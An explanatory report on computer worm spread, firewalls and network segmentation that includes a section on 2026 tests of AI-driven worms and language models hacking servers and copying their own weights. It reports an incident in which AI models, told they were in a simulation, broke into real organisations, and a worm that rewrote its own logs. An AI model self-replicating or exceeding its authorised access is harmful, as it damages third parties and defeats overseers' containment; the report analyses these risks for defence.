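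Cleaning can be added to Staniford's equation as a rate *D*:

da/dt = K a (1 − a) − D a

When *a* is very small, this is close to (*K* − *D*)*a*, which is negative if *D* is larger than *K*. If *K* is larger, the infection grows until the infected share of machines reaches 1 − *D*/*K*. As long as cleaned machines can catch the virus again, the share stays at that level, because owners clean machines as fast as the virus infects others. If machines infect others five times as fast as owners clean them, the share is 80%.

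White and colleagues simulated a virus spreading among 100 machines, both above and below the threshold. When the birth rate was five times the death rate, the number of infected machines rose and then held steady. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached only a handful of machines before it disappeared. Even above the threshold, a virus could die out by chance while it had infected few machines.

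Thousands of PC viruses existed by 1995, but IBM had seen fewer than 10% of them in real incidents. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), this was partly because many were below the threshold.

Changes in how people used computers could make a virus less common. The Brain virus of 1987 spread when people started their PCs from an infected diskette and then inserted other diskettes. As PCs with hard disks became common, people seldom started them from diskettes, and Brain became rare.

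In early 1992, a scare led people to remove viruses from their PCs faster. News stories predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of PCs on 6 March. People queued to buy antivirus software and checked their machines. They found little of Michelangelo, and about three times as much of an older virus called Stoned. The predicted disaster did not happen, and IBM recorded fewer virus incidents of any kind for the next few months.

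Diskette viruses took months or years to become widespread, so people had a chance to contain them by cleaning infected machines. White and colleagues also found that a virus can spread much more slowly than exponentially when people share software mostly within small groups. Worms that try random addresses aren't limited by these groups. *Internet Quarantine* observed that worms infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than the older viruses did, while people clean up at about the same pace as before. It concluded that most of the threshold assumptions in earlier work no longer held.

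According to the equation, to keep Code Red below the threshold, owners would have had to clean the average infected machine within 1/*K* of an hour, or about 33 minutes at a *K* of 1.8. For Slammer, they would have had about eight and a half seconds. Restarting a machine removed Code Red but left the flaw in place, and on 19 July the worm was so active that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. Patching most of the affected machines took sixteen days.

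### Whether the worms ran out of machines

Slammer came close to infecting every machine it could. Many sites started to block its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion. The blocks worked well because few people needed the kind of traffic the worm used. But Moore and colleagues concluded that they did nothing to limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had reached almost all of those machines long before the blocks began.

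Researchers disagree about how many of the Internet's vulnerable servers Code Red infected. Staniford thought it had probably infected almost all of them in about twelve hours. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) estimated that it had infected only about 60% of those online at 19:00 UTC, five hours before it stopped. The number of probes fell from 20:00 onwards, which cannot happen in the simple model, where infected machines stay infected and keep probing at the same rate. Zou and colleagues attributed the fall to people cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines, and thought that the worm's own traffic had slowed it by overloading some routers. They noted that more than 150,000 infected machines had stopped probing before midnight.

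Their explanation of the fall is convincing, but the 60% figure is less certain. They adjusted five values to make their curve match the data, and other combinations might match it nearly as well but give a different percentage. Some of the machines may also have gone quiet because the worm was programmed to stop, since most of those that went quiet did so in the last hour before midnight.

The worm returned on 1 August, and this time it did run short of machines to infect. Staniford reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001) that the same curve fitted again, with a *K* of only about 0.7. Since *K* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, he inferred that there were a little less than half as many as in July.

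The two outbreaks are hard to reconcile if Code Red infected every vulnerable computer in July. The 275,000 addresses that Moore and colleagues counted on 1 August are 77% of the July total, not less than half. If 275,000 was nearly the whole vulnerable population in August, the July population must have been around 600,000, and the worm had infected only about 60% of it when it stopped. That agrees with Zou and colleagues, but may be a coincidence. The August outbreak grew through the American night, when many office computers were off, which alone would have lowered *K*. Computers whose addresses changed during the day would have inflated both counts.

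People had time to act against Code Red, and some did. But even if it had infected all 600,000 machines, that would have been less than twice the 359,000 it did infect. Zou and colleagues cite a survey that found about 6 million web servers running Microsoft's software in June 2001. The infected machines were about 6% of that number, and 600,000 would have been 10%.

A worm ten times as fast as Slammer, attacking the same flaw, could have finished in a minute, but it would still have infected roughly the same 75,000 machines. Greater speed does, however, put less common programs at risk. Before Slammer, people thought that a program on fewer than about 20,000 machines was fairly safe from random-scanning worms, because a random probe so rarely hit one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

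## What autonomous AI attackers have done in tests

In 2026, an AI-driven worm in a laboratory took about five days to spread to half of a network of 33 machines. Slammer, which could exploit only one flaw, had infected most of its 75,000 machines within ten minutes. The AI worm was far slower, but it exploited many different flaws to get into machines.

### Fixed attacks and improvised ones

Code Red and Slammer each exploited a single flaw, and the Morris worm had a handful of ways in. Their creators chose these attacks beforehand, so a machine was safe from a worm if it lacked the flaws that worm exploited or if its owner had patched them.

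An autonomous attacker can examine each machine, guess its weak point and choose an attack to match. If that fails, it can try something else. The systems in these tests use a large language model to do this, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can also write code and run commands. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, call the older approach "encoded logic" and the newer one "generated logic".

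A worm that improvises can infect any machine with a flaw it is able to find and use, so it is no longer limited to machines that share one particular flaw. But improvising is slower. Slammer treated every address the same way, while the worm that Guan and colleagues built had to query its language model hundreds of times for each target.

### A worm on a test network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, used an *open-weight* model from 2025, which anybody can download and run. They set up an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's network, with servers, workstations and small connected devices running various versions of Linux and Windows. They ran the test 15 times, each time releasing the worm from one attacking machine and leaving it alone for a week.

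On average, the worm found 31.3 flaws in the 33-machine network, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The researchers also report that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws found. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, which made its logs unreliable, so the researchers confirmed each infection by checking the machine itself.

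The conditions were about as favourable to the worm as they could be. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could contact all the others. Even so, the worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of the machines in a week.

Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. It spread as far as it did because other copies kept trying the machines that had resisted. In two-thirds of the failures, it had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable attack but made careless mistakes in the code. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes.

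The model could also exploit flaws newer than its training data. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and let the worm read the published descriptions. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The worm infected half the network in five days, or about three machines a day. Starting from one machine, that is four doublings of roughly 30 hours each, more than 12,000 times Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But a doubling time overstates the worm's growth, because the number of infected machines rose in a straight line at first and then more slowly. A network of 33 machines is probably too small to show whether a larger outbreak would grow exponentially.

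A real worm of this kind might have been slower still, because it would have had to capture its own *GPUs*, the powerful chips that language models run on. In the experiment, the researchers let all copies of the worm share one pool of GPUs. In a separate test on machines with GPUs attached, the worm installed both its model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Copying the model as well

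A month earlier, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested a stricter kind of copying in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told AI systems to break into a server and install a complete language model there, including its *weights*, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

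| Attacking model | Model it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
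| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their Claude and GPT models, so those models could not copy themselves and installed Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing software, and does not show that Claude can escape from Anthropic's computers.

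Air and colleagues left refusals out of their headline rates. That is reasonable for measuring ability, since anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safety training. The omission matters more for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half of the requests and is available only through OpenAI.

The targets were easy. Each was a website built for the study, with one simple flaw and no defences. Each site also held login details for the server it ran on, which is rare on real websites, and the attacker's instructions specified which machine to attack.

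The copies could make further copies, though less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, the chance of succeeding on all three servers with one attempt at each would be about one in a thousand, although a real attacker could keep retrying.

In another run, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy took about 54 minutes, which is not much slower than Code Red, whose infected machines each infected another about every 33 minutes at first. But Code Red found its own targets, while the researchers had arranged each server in advance. They think the main obstacle in practice would be finding reachable servers that have suitable GPUs and are easy enough to break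 into.

The improvement between models may matter more than any single rate. Success on the same task rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

### Household devices

Few homes have a server-grade GPU, so a worm that needs one could not run on most of the world's machines. In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheaper devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes.

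A small model could already run on most such hardware. One with 9 billion *parameters* (the numbers in its weights) got a model working on eight of the nine types of device tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of self-copying, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did complete the sequence. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the test, in which eight cloud computers stood in for Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Their forecast applies to a simplified test, and real devices would be harder.

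They expect such a worm to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, it would take 60 days to grow from one device to a million, and a little over three months to reach 2.5 billion, half of the roughly 5 billion devices online. It would get that far only if nearly every device had a flaw it could use and nobody tried to stop it for three months, and neither is realistic.

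At that pace, cleaning infected devices could work again. Under the equation Staniford applied to Code Red, a worm that doubles every three days dies out if owners clean the average infected device within about four days. But owners of television boxes rarely check them for malware, and millions of boxes have stayed in botnets for months. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm running on its victims' own devices would also have no central point where it could be shut off.

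### A hardened network

The machines in all these tests were easy to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how well models do against better security. It uses simulated company networks to test whether an attacker that already has a foothold can take over the rest of the network, but not whether it can copy itself.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's small, weakly defended test network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

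The institute and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in the autumn, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

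AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes the test's designers had not intended. Nobody had planted a way in, so the result is a better guide to real networks than a test with a flaw on every machine.

The test still differed from a real attack in several ways. No defenders were watching the network or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, which probably made the task easier, though it is hard to tell by how much. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public.

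AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can either find zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top "Elite" class. Since it did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels can't be a very exact guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

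### Outside the laboratory

By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a case of an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. One could have spread unrecognised, because an infected machine may not show whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI chose the attack.

AI systems have also broken into real organisations. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its Claude model did 80–90% of the work. According to Guan and colleagues, people still stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign.

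Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies on its own in July 2026, and that days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no Internet access. The test systems were online because of a misunderstanding with a partner, and the models treated real targets as part of the exercise.

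None of these systems was a worm, but the July incidents show that an AI attacker can do real damage without anyone intending it, and that laboratories can't assume their containment will work.

### Easy tests and old ideas

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, dismissed Anthropic's device study within a day. Nolan quotes his objections that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline claimed. Other critics objected that the controlling model had run on a different computer from the ones it was spreading to, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

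The missing passwords are a serious problem for the study, because a test on devices without passwords can show that a model can install itself, but not how many real devices it could enter. The instruction to spread matters less, because a criminal would give the same one, though it would matter if the worry were that AI systems will start copying themselves unasked. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although success on its self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

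Zhou and Freeman called their own tests simplified. Guan and colleagues defend their easy network by saying they wanted to test only whether a model could reason its way into many different machines. They also argue that most real attacks rely on known flaws and bad settings like the ones they planted. Air and colleagues say their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in, and that AI hacking skill is improving separately. The Zero Energy result, seven months later, supports that last point.

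Some sceptics accept the results but doubt that they are new. The summary of *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reads: "The AI worm isn't a breakthrough. It's a confirmation." Earlier examples give this view some support. The Morris worm already had several ways into a machine, security testers have long had tools that try many attacks automatically, and researchers in 2025 had seen an open-weight model copy itself onto a machine it already had access to.

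Guan and colleagues reply that the older tools follow rules written in advance and cannot make sense of an unfamiliar machine. They say only the combination of improvised attacks, self-copying and the use of stolen computing power is new. Expert opinion has shifted quickly. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested five leading models and found that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-copying but were improving rapidly.

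The sceptics could make more of the fact that no test has put all the difficult parts together:

| Test | Copied itself? | Targets | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | yes, mostly with shared GPUs | 33 machines with planted flaws, undefended | 61.8% of machines in a week, on average |
| Air and colleagues | yes, with all its weights | one simple, undefended website at a time | three copies in a row in 2 h 41 min |
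| Zhou and Freeman | yes, but small models failed | eight simulated devices without passwords | all eight in four of five trials |
| AISI | no | one hardened network, no active defenders | solved in every completed run |

AI models have copied themselves only on easy targets. Other models beat a hardened network, but they were not required to copy themselves. Nobody has published a test in which an AI worm faced defenders who were trying to stop it.

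### Computing power, size and noise

The AI worm in Guan and colleagues' study ran its model on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having one. The researchers say that millions of GPUs of this class have shipped over the past four years. Even if ten million separate machines each had one, they would make up 0.2% of 5 billion devices.

That limits how many machines can run the worm's model, but not how many it can infect, because one model can direct attacks from many machines. Each infected machine without a GPU adds to the load on those that have one. Slammer didn't have this problem, because every machine it infected could attack as effectively as the others until the network clogged up.

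Large models also take a long time to copy. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits a second, or 16 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. Smaller models are faster to send and run on cheaper hardware. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a 26-billion-parameter model ran on 15 television boxes working together, but only slowly.

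The most capable models are much bigger. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, about 185 times as many as Qwen3.6-27B. They need a data centre, so an attacker has to either use them through a company that can notice the attack and cut off access, or steal the weights and find somewhere to run them.

This protection weakens as open-weight models catch up. In 2025 they trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. With a similar lag, they could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. However, AISI has warned against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps, and a model as capable as Astra might still be too large to run on most captured machines.

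AI worms have also been easy to detect so far, because scanning a network, moving 100 gigabytes of weights and running a GPU at full load all leave traces. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so it behaved in recognisable ways, but they warn that a criminal might build one that hides. Large transfers and busy GPUs are also normal in a company that does a lot of AI work.

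Defenders also have to be looking for intruders. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by the security firm Mandiant that organisations took a median of ten days to detect one. Guan and colleagues' worm reached half of its network in five days.

### Two attackers

Whether a given barrier would hold depends on how capable the attacker is, so it is useful to define two.

The *tested attacker* can do what AI systems did in the tests of 2026, under similar conditions. When it spreads by itself, it runs on an open-weight model and needs powerful GPUs on at least some of the machines it captures. It gets in through known flaws, weak passwords and bad settings, takes about an hour or more for each new machine, and fails often. When one of the best closed models directs it, it can also find some zero-days and take over a hardened but unmonitored network within a day or two, but then it depends on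 a data centre that somebody can switch off. No test has shown that it can evade active defenders or spread beyond a few dozen machines.

The *stronger attacker* is hypothetical. It can find zero-days in most widely used software and meets both parts of OpenAI's definition of "Critical". It runs on captured machines, where no company can cut it off. It takes minutes per target, rarely fails, and can hide from defenders and adapt to what they do. It still cannot reach a machine that has no connection of any kind, send data faster than the network allows, forge a secure digital signature without the key, or run its model without computing power.

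## Firewalls and separated networks

The Blaster worm infected at least 8 million Windows computers in 2003 and 2004. It needed only an unpatched machine that accepted connections from unknown computers. Firewalls and home routers now block most such connections. This lowers the share of machines an attack can reach, which is one of the three factors that set the upper bound on what a single flaw can do. Firewalls and routers do much less against an attacker who is already inside a network or has a valid password.

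### What each barrier does to an incoming connection

An Internet connection goes to a particular machine and *port*, a number that shows which program the connection is for. Websites usually use port 80. If a program has a flaw, anyone who can connect to its port may be able to take over the machine. Blaster used port 135, where Windows offered a service that Microsoft did not intend for the open Internet.

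A *firewall* checks each connection against a list of rules and blocks any that the rules don't allow. It can run on the computer itself or on a device at the edge of a network. On a home computer, it usually allows outgoing connections and the replies to them, and drops everything else. An attack from outside then doesn't reach the software flaw it targets, even though the flaw is still there.

*Network address translation*, or NAT, does much the same by accident. A home router has one public address for the whole household. When a laptop opens a website, the router records which device made the request and passes the reply back to it. If a connection arrives that no device requested, the router has nowhere to send it and drops it, unless the owner has set up a rule to forward it. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (Rye, Levin and Beverly, 2025) calls NAT the Internet's de facto firewall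 and reports that it has confined botnets that scan for household devices almost entirely to the routers themselves and to webcams, whose owners often set up such a rule.

*Segmentation* means dividing a network so that one infected machine can reach only a few others. Office PCs might have access to the mail server but not to the payroll database or one another. With *zero-trust* access, users and machines have to prove their identity for every request, even from inside the network.

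Malware can't spread over a network to a machine that isn't connected to one. People can still carry it in on a USB stick, which is probably how Stuxnet got into an Iranian uranium plant.

### Blaster

Microsoft released the patch for the flaw that Blaster later exploited on 16 July 2003. According to Donelan's *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks*, the US Department of Homeland Security issued warnings on 24 and 30 July, and from 25 July Internet providers reported more probing of port 135. Blaster appeared on 11 August.

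The first estimates were far too low. A network telescope covering 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses recorded about 106,000 infected addresses on the busiest day. In January 2004, Microsoft released an online removal tool for the worm. HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004) reported that about 8 million computers had used the tool by early April, and that Microsoft's update service had found the worm 16 million times. The higher figure may count a computer again each time its owner postponed the cleaning, but Microsoft thought it was closer to the true number.

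Even the lower figure is 75 times what the telescope detected in a day. Part of the difference arose because Microsoft counted over months and because some infected machines shared a public address. Blocking port 135 probably made the undercount worse, because a provider that drops a worm's outgoing probes also hides the infected machine from any telescope. Donelan warned that telescopes would miss many infections by Nachi, a worm that appeared a week after Blaster.

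In *Win32/Blaster*, a 2005 case study, Microsoft's Matthew Braverman wrote that the worm had spread to more computers than any other malware in history. That can't be true if ILOVEYOU caused 50 million infections, but Microsoft at least explained how it got its number for Blaster.

### Blocking at the provider

Some providers acted before the worm arrived. The American provider Cox expected to be filtering port 135 everywhere by 10 August, the day before the outbreak, according to a company notice copied to a mailing list (Joey, 2003, *Cox is blocking port 135*). Cox was following the government's advice and had already seen a sharp rise in infected customers that week.

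Other providers began filtering later. Shankland (2003), a Comcast customer near San Francisco, noticed on 12 August that Comcast had begun to drop port 135 connections from outside its network. But probes kept coming from other Comcast customers, because a filter at the edge of a provider's network can't stop the worm from spreading between customers inside it.

Filters on each customer's own connection avoid that problem. The Canadian provider FCI Broadband blocked the port on 11 August. The next day its network planner, Segal (2003), wrote in *Port blocking last resort in fight against virus* that the infection rate had fallen "significantly", though he gave no figures, and that one customer had complained.

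*Internet Service Providers* (Dudney, 2003) described how an Australian provider blocked the Windows ports for all its customers that autumn, after Microsoft announced more flaws like the one Blaster had used. Only two customers asked for an exemption. Dudney admitted that figures on the benefit were hard to get, but he ran a small experiment on ports that spammers used. He set up a decoy that looked like an *open proxy*, a machine that forwards anybody's traffic. Spammers found it within ten hours, and in its first 25 hours it received 52,263 messages for 785,519 recipients. He then moved the decoy to a new address behind the filter, where it received none in another 25 hours.

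Each test used one decoy for about a day, and the attackers were spammers, not a worm. Still, the result is hard to explain without the filter, and neither spammers nor a worm can reach a blocked port.

Providers can block only ports that few customers need over the Internet. Dudney pointed out that they couldn't do the same for a flaw in web servers, because blocking port 80 would cut off legitimate websites. This kind of filter would therefore have been little use against Code Red, which had attacked web servers two years earlier.

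In a guide for network operators, Barry Greene writes that large providers such as Comcast still block commonly attacked ports and that Canada requires such filtering. He adds that this filtering doesn't replace a customer's own firewall.

### The firewall in Service Pack 2

Windows XP had a firewall, but most people had to know about it and turn it on. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Shows Off Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) reported from a security conference that the firewall's replacement would be on by default. Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP, in August 2004.

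Naraine (2005) reported in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* that Microsoft was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day. About 79% of the removals were from the original Windows XP and 21% from Service Pack 1, with almost none from machines updated to Service Pack 2. Jason Garms of Microsoft gave the firewall much of the credit for the near absence of Blaster on Service Pack 2.

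This doesn't show how much the firewall helped, because Service Pack 2 also patched the flaw that Blaster exploited. An updated machine would have been safe from the worm even with its firewall off.

Comparisons across many kinds of malware are more useful, though they have the same weakness. HITB's *Windows 15 times more resilient with XP SP2* (2005) reported that a Microsoft analysis found computers with Service Pack 2 were 15 times less likely to have some of the most dangerous malware than those with earlier versions of XP. Two months later, Microsoft gave a range of 13 to 15 times, according to Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* (2005).

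CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) covered a larger set of data, from a removal tool that had run on 270 million computers in a single month. Computers running Service Pack 2 made up 89% of those from which the tool had removed malware, but mostly because so many people had it. After adjusting for how often the tool ran on each version, Microsoft put Service Pack 2's share at 3% and the combined share of the two older versions of XP at 63%, so the older versions' average rate was about ten times as high.

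The gap between Service Pack 2 and the original Windows XP was smaller in the first half of 2007. Microsoft reported that the tool cleaned 60% fewer computers running Windows Vista than running XP Service Pack 2, and removed 91.5% less malware from Vista than from XP without a service pack. These figures imply that Service Pack 2's rate was about a fifth of the original XP's (0.085 / 0.40 ≈ 0.21).

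The update was associated with a five- to fifteenfold drop in infections, depending on the malware and the year. Nobody has measured how much of that drop came from the firewall. The same update turned on automatic patching, and people who install updates are probably more careful in other ways. Braverman told CRN that he couldn't claim Service Pack 2 was the only reason for its low rate. Much of the malware in these counts arrived by e-mail or through websites, which a firewall on incoming connections doesn't stop.

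### Did firewalls end the big network worms?

In May 2005, Microsoft (2005) noted that just over a year had passed since the last major network worm, Sasser. Debby Fry Wilson, who directed communications about the company's response to security problems, attributed the gap to the default firewall, automatic updates and greater awareness of the need for up-to-date antivirus software.

Outside experts doubted that Microsoft had caused the lull in major worms. Naraine (2005), in *Sasser*, quoted an analyst who called it a coincidence. Marc Maiffret, a founder of the security firm eEye, said Microsoft had nothing to do with it. He said criminals had lost interest in worms that attract attention because such worms prompt people to patch. He added that there had been only about five major worms in five years, so a year without one was about average.

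Maiffret was right about the year, because if major worms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance of none in a given year is e⁻¹, or 37%. But the next network worm to infect millions of machines, Conficker, didn't appear until November 2008, four and a half years after Sasser. At the same rate, the chance of a gap that long would be e⁻⁴·⁵, about 1%, so something had changed.

In the year after Sasser, Microsoft issued 32 "critical" bulletins about flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user, so a shortage of flaws doesn't explain the decline in large worm outbreaks. Faster patching, fewer reachable machines and criminals' changing motives probably all contributed. Worms could reach fewer machines for several reasons. O'Reilly's *Four Minutes to Infection?* explains that even an old copy of Windows often had some protection from the internet provider's filters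 or a home router, whether or not its owner knew.

Firewalls therefore deserve a good part of the credit for the decline, though the evidence isn't enough to give a percentage. They didn't end network worms. In January 2009 the antivirus firm F-Secure estimated that the Conficker worm had infected about 9 million machines (Prince, 2009, *Millions Hit with Windows Worm as Infection Spreads*). Others disputed the figure but agreed that the total was in the millions.

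### IPv6 and the return of direct contact

IPv6 makes it harder for malware to find devices, because there are too many addresses to scan at random. But it also makes devices easier to reach once found, because each one can have its own public address, so homes no longer need NAT.

A standard IPv6 subnet, the address block for a single local network, has 2⁶⁴ addresses. The table shows how long trying them all would take at 55 million probes a second, the rate that all Slammer-infected machines reached together.

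| | Addresses | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| All of IPv4 | 4.3 billion | 78 seconds |
| One IPv6 subnet | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 10,600 years |
| All of IPv6 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 2 × 10²³ years |

If the same machines moved from IPv4 to IPv6, a random probe would be 2⁹⁶ times less likely to hit a vulnerable one, and the infection rate would fall by the same factor. Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds would become 2 × 10²² years.

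In *Worm Propagation Strategies in an IPv6 Internet* (2006), Bellovin, Cheswick and Keromytis agreed that random search would be impractical. But they warned against relying on the size of the address space for protection, because worms can find addresses in use by other means. Worms that spread by e-mail wouldn't be affected at all.

Two decades later, Rye and colleagues showed that the warning was justified. They received answers from 93.8 million IPv6 addresses, including 14.9 million that belonged to devices inside home networks in 144 countries. They reached 11 times as many HP printers over IPv6 as the search engine Shodan finds in all of IPv4. They also reached thousands of iPhones and smart lights that NAT would have hidden. The size of a subnet protects a device only if the device's address is hard to guess, and many of these addresses were not.

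An address that answers isn't necessarily vulnerable, and one device can have several addresses. If each of the 14.9 million addresses were a separate device, they would be 0.3% of the 5 billion online. That is a minimum, since Rye and colleagues searched only part of the network and followed rules that a criminal would ignore. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) measured the equipment at the edge of customers' networks in dozens of regions and found security risks from exposure in 2.5% of the reachable services.

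Rye and colleagues knew of no botnet of household devices that had yet spread over IPv6. A home router can guard against such spread by refusing unrequested IPv6 connections, as NAT does for IPv4, but a laboratory study they cite found that most of the ten routers it tested did not have this kind of firewall on by default. Devices can also choose random addresses and change them often, as the standards have long recommended.

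### Once an attacker is inside

NAT blocked the fastest way for malware to spread, in which any infected machine can attack any other. It didn't prevent the big television-box botnets of 2025 and 2026, because malware already in the home makes outgoing connections, which routers allow. But even Kimwolf needed proxy software inside the home to get past the router.

In the AI tests of 2026, the attackers didn't have to get past an outer firewall. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on an undivided network, which they call a worst case. They recommend segmentation and zero-trust access against such worms, but their experiment could not show how much either would help.

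The evidence on AI systems moving through networks is not encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened network, and Guan and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of systems that used large commercial models but did not copy themselves. In one, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments. In the other, ARTEMIS did better than nine of ten professional security testers on an organisation's live network.

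An attack on a segmented network can be modeled as an epidemic in which each segment is one patient. An attacker who controls one segment breaks into *R* others from there, on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected total number of compromised segments, including the first, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*). If *R* is above 1, the attack can keep growing until no segments are left to compromise.

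In an invented example, each segment is allowed to contact ten others, and an attacker gets through one time in twenty. *R* is then 0.5, and the company loses an average of two segments per break-in. A better attacker who gets through one time in five has an *R* of 2 and could take most of the network. If the company cuts the allowed contacts from ten to four, this attacker's *R* falls to 0.8, and the average loss is five segments. Segmentation that works very well against one attacker can therefore fail against another who is only a few times more capable.

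Firewalls and separated networks have to let some connections through. Remote access lets employees in from outside, and a firewall can't distinguish an employee from somebody who has stolen the employee's password. Many companies manage all their machines through one cloud service, so an intruder with an administrator's account there can send commands to every segment at once. In 2017, NotPetya spread through whole company networks partly by using passwords it found on infected machines. Companies can reduce this risk by giving each segment its own administrators, requiring a physical security key as well as a password, and having a second person approve commands that go to every machine.

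The outer firewall should mostly stop the tested attacker when it runs on an open-weight model, because it can't use a known flaw or a weak password on a machine it can't contact. Segmentation should slow it further, since more than half its attempts failed even on an undefended network. If one of the best closed models directs the attack, separation inside a company probably delays the attack by hours or days, which helps only if somebody is watching the network. IPv6 makes little difference to either attacker, because an attacker that spends hours on each target doesn't depend on guessing addresses at random.

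The stronger attacker would find flaws in firewalls and remote-access systems too, since they are software. It could also steal passwords and pose as an ordinary user. Firewalls would still force it to break into one network after another, whereas Slammer could attack any exposed machine directly, but they would not firmly limit how far it could spread. Physically disconnecting machines would, as long as nobody carried the malware across, but most machines are of little use without a connection.

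## Patching before and during an outbreak

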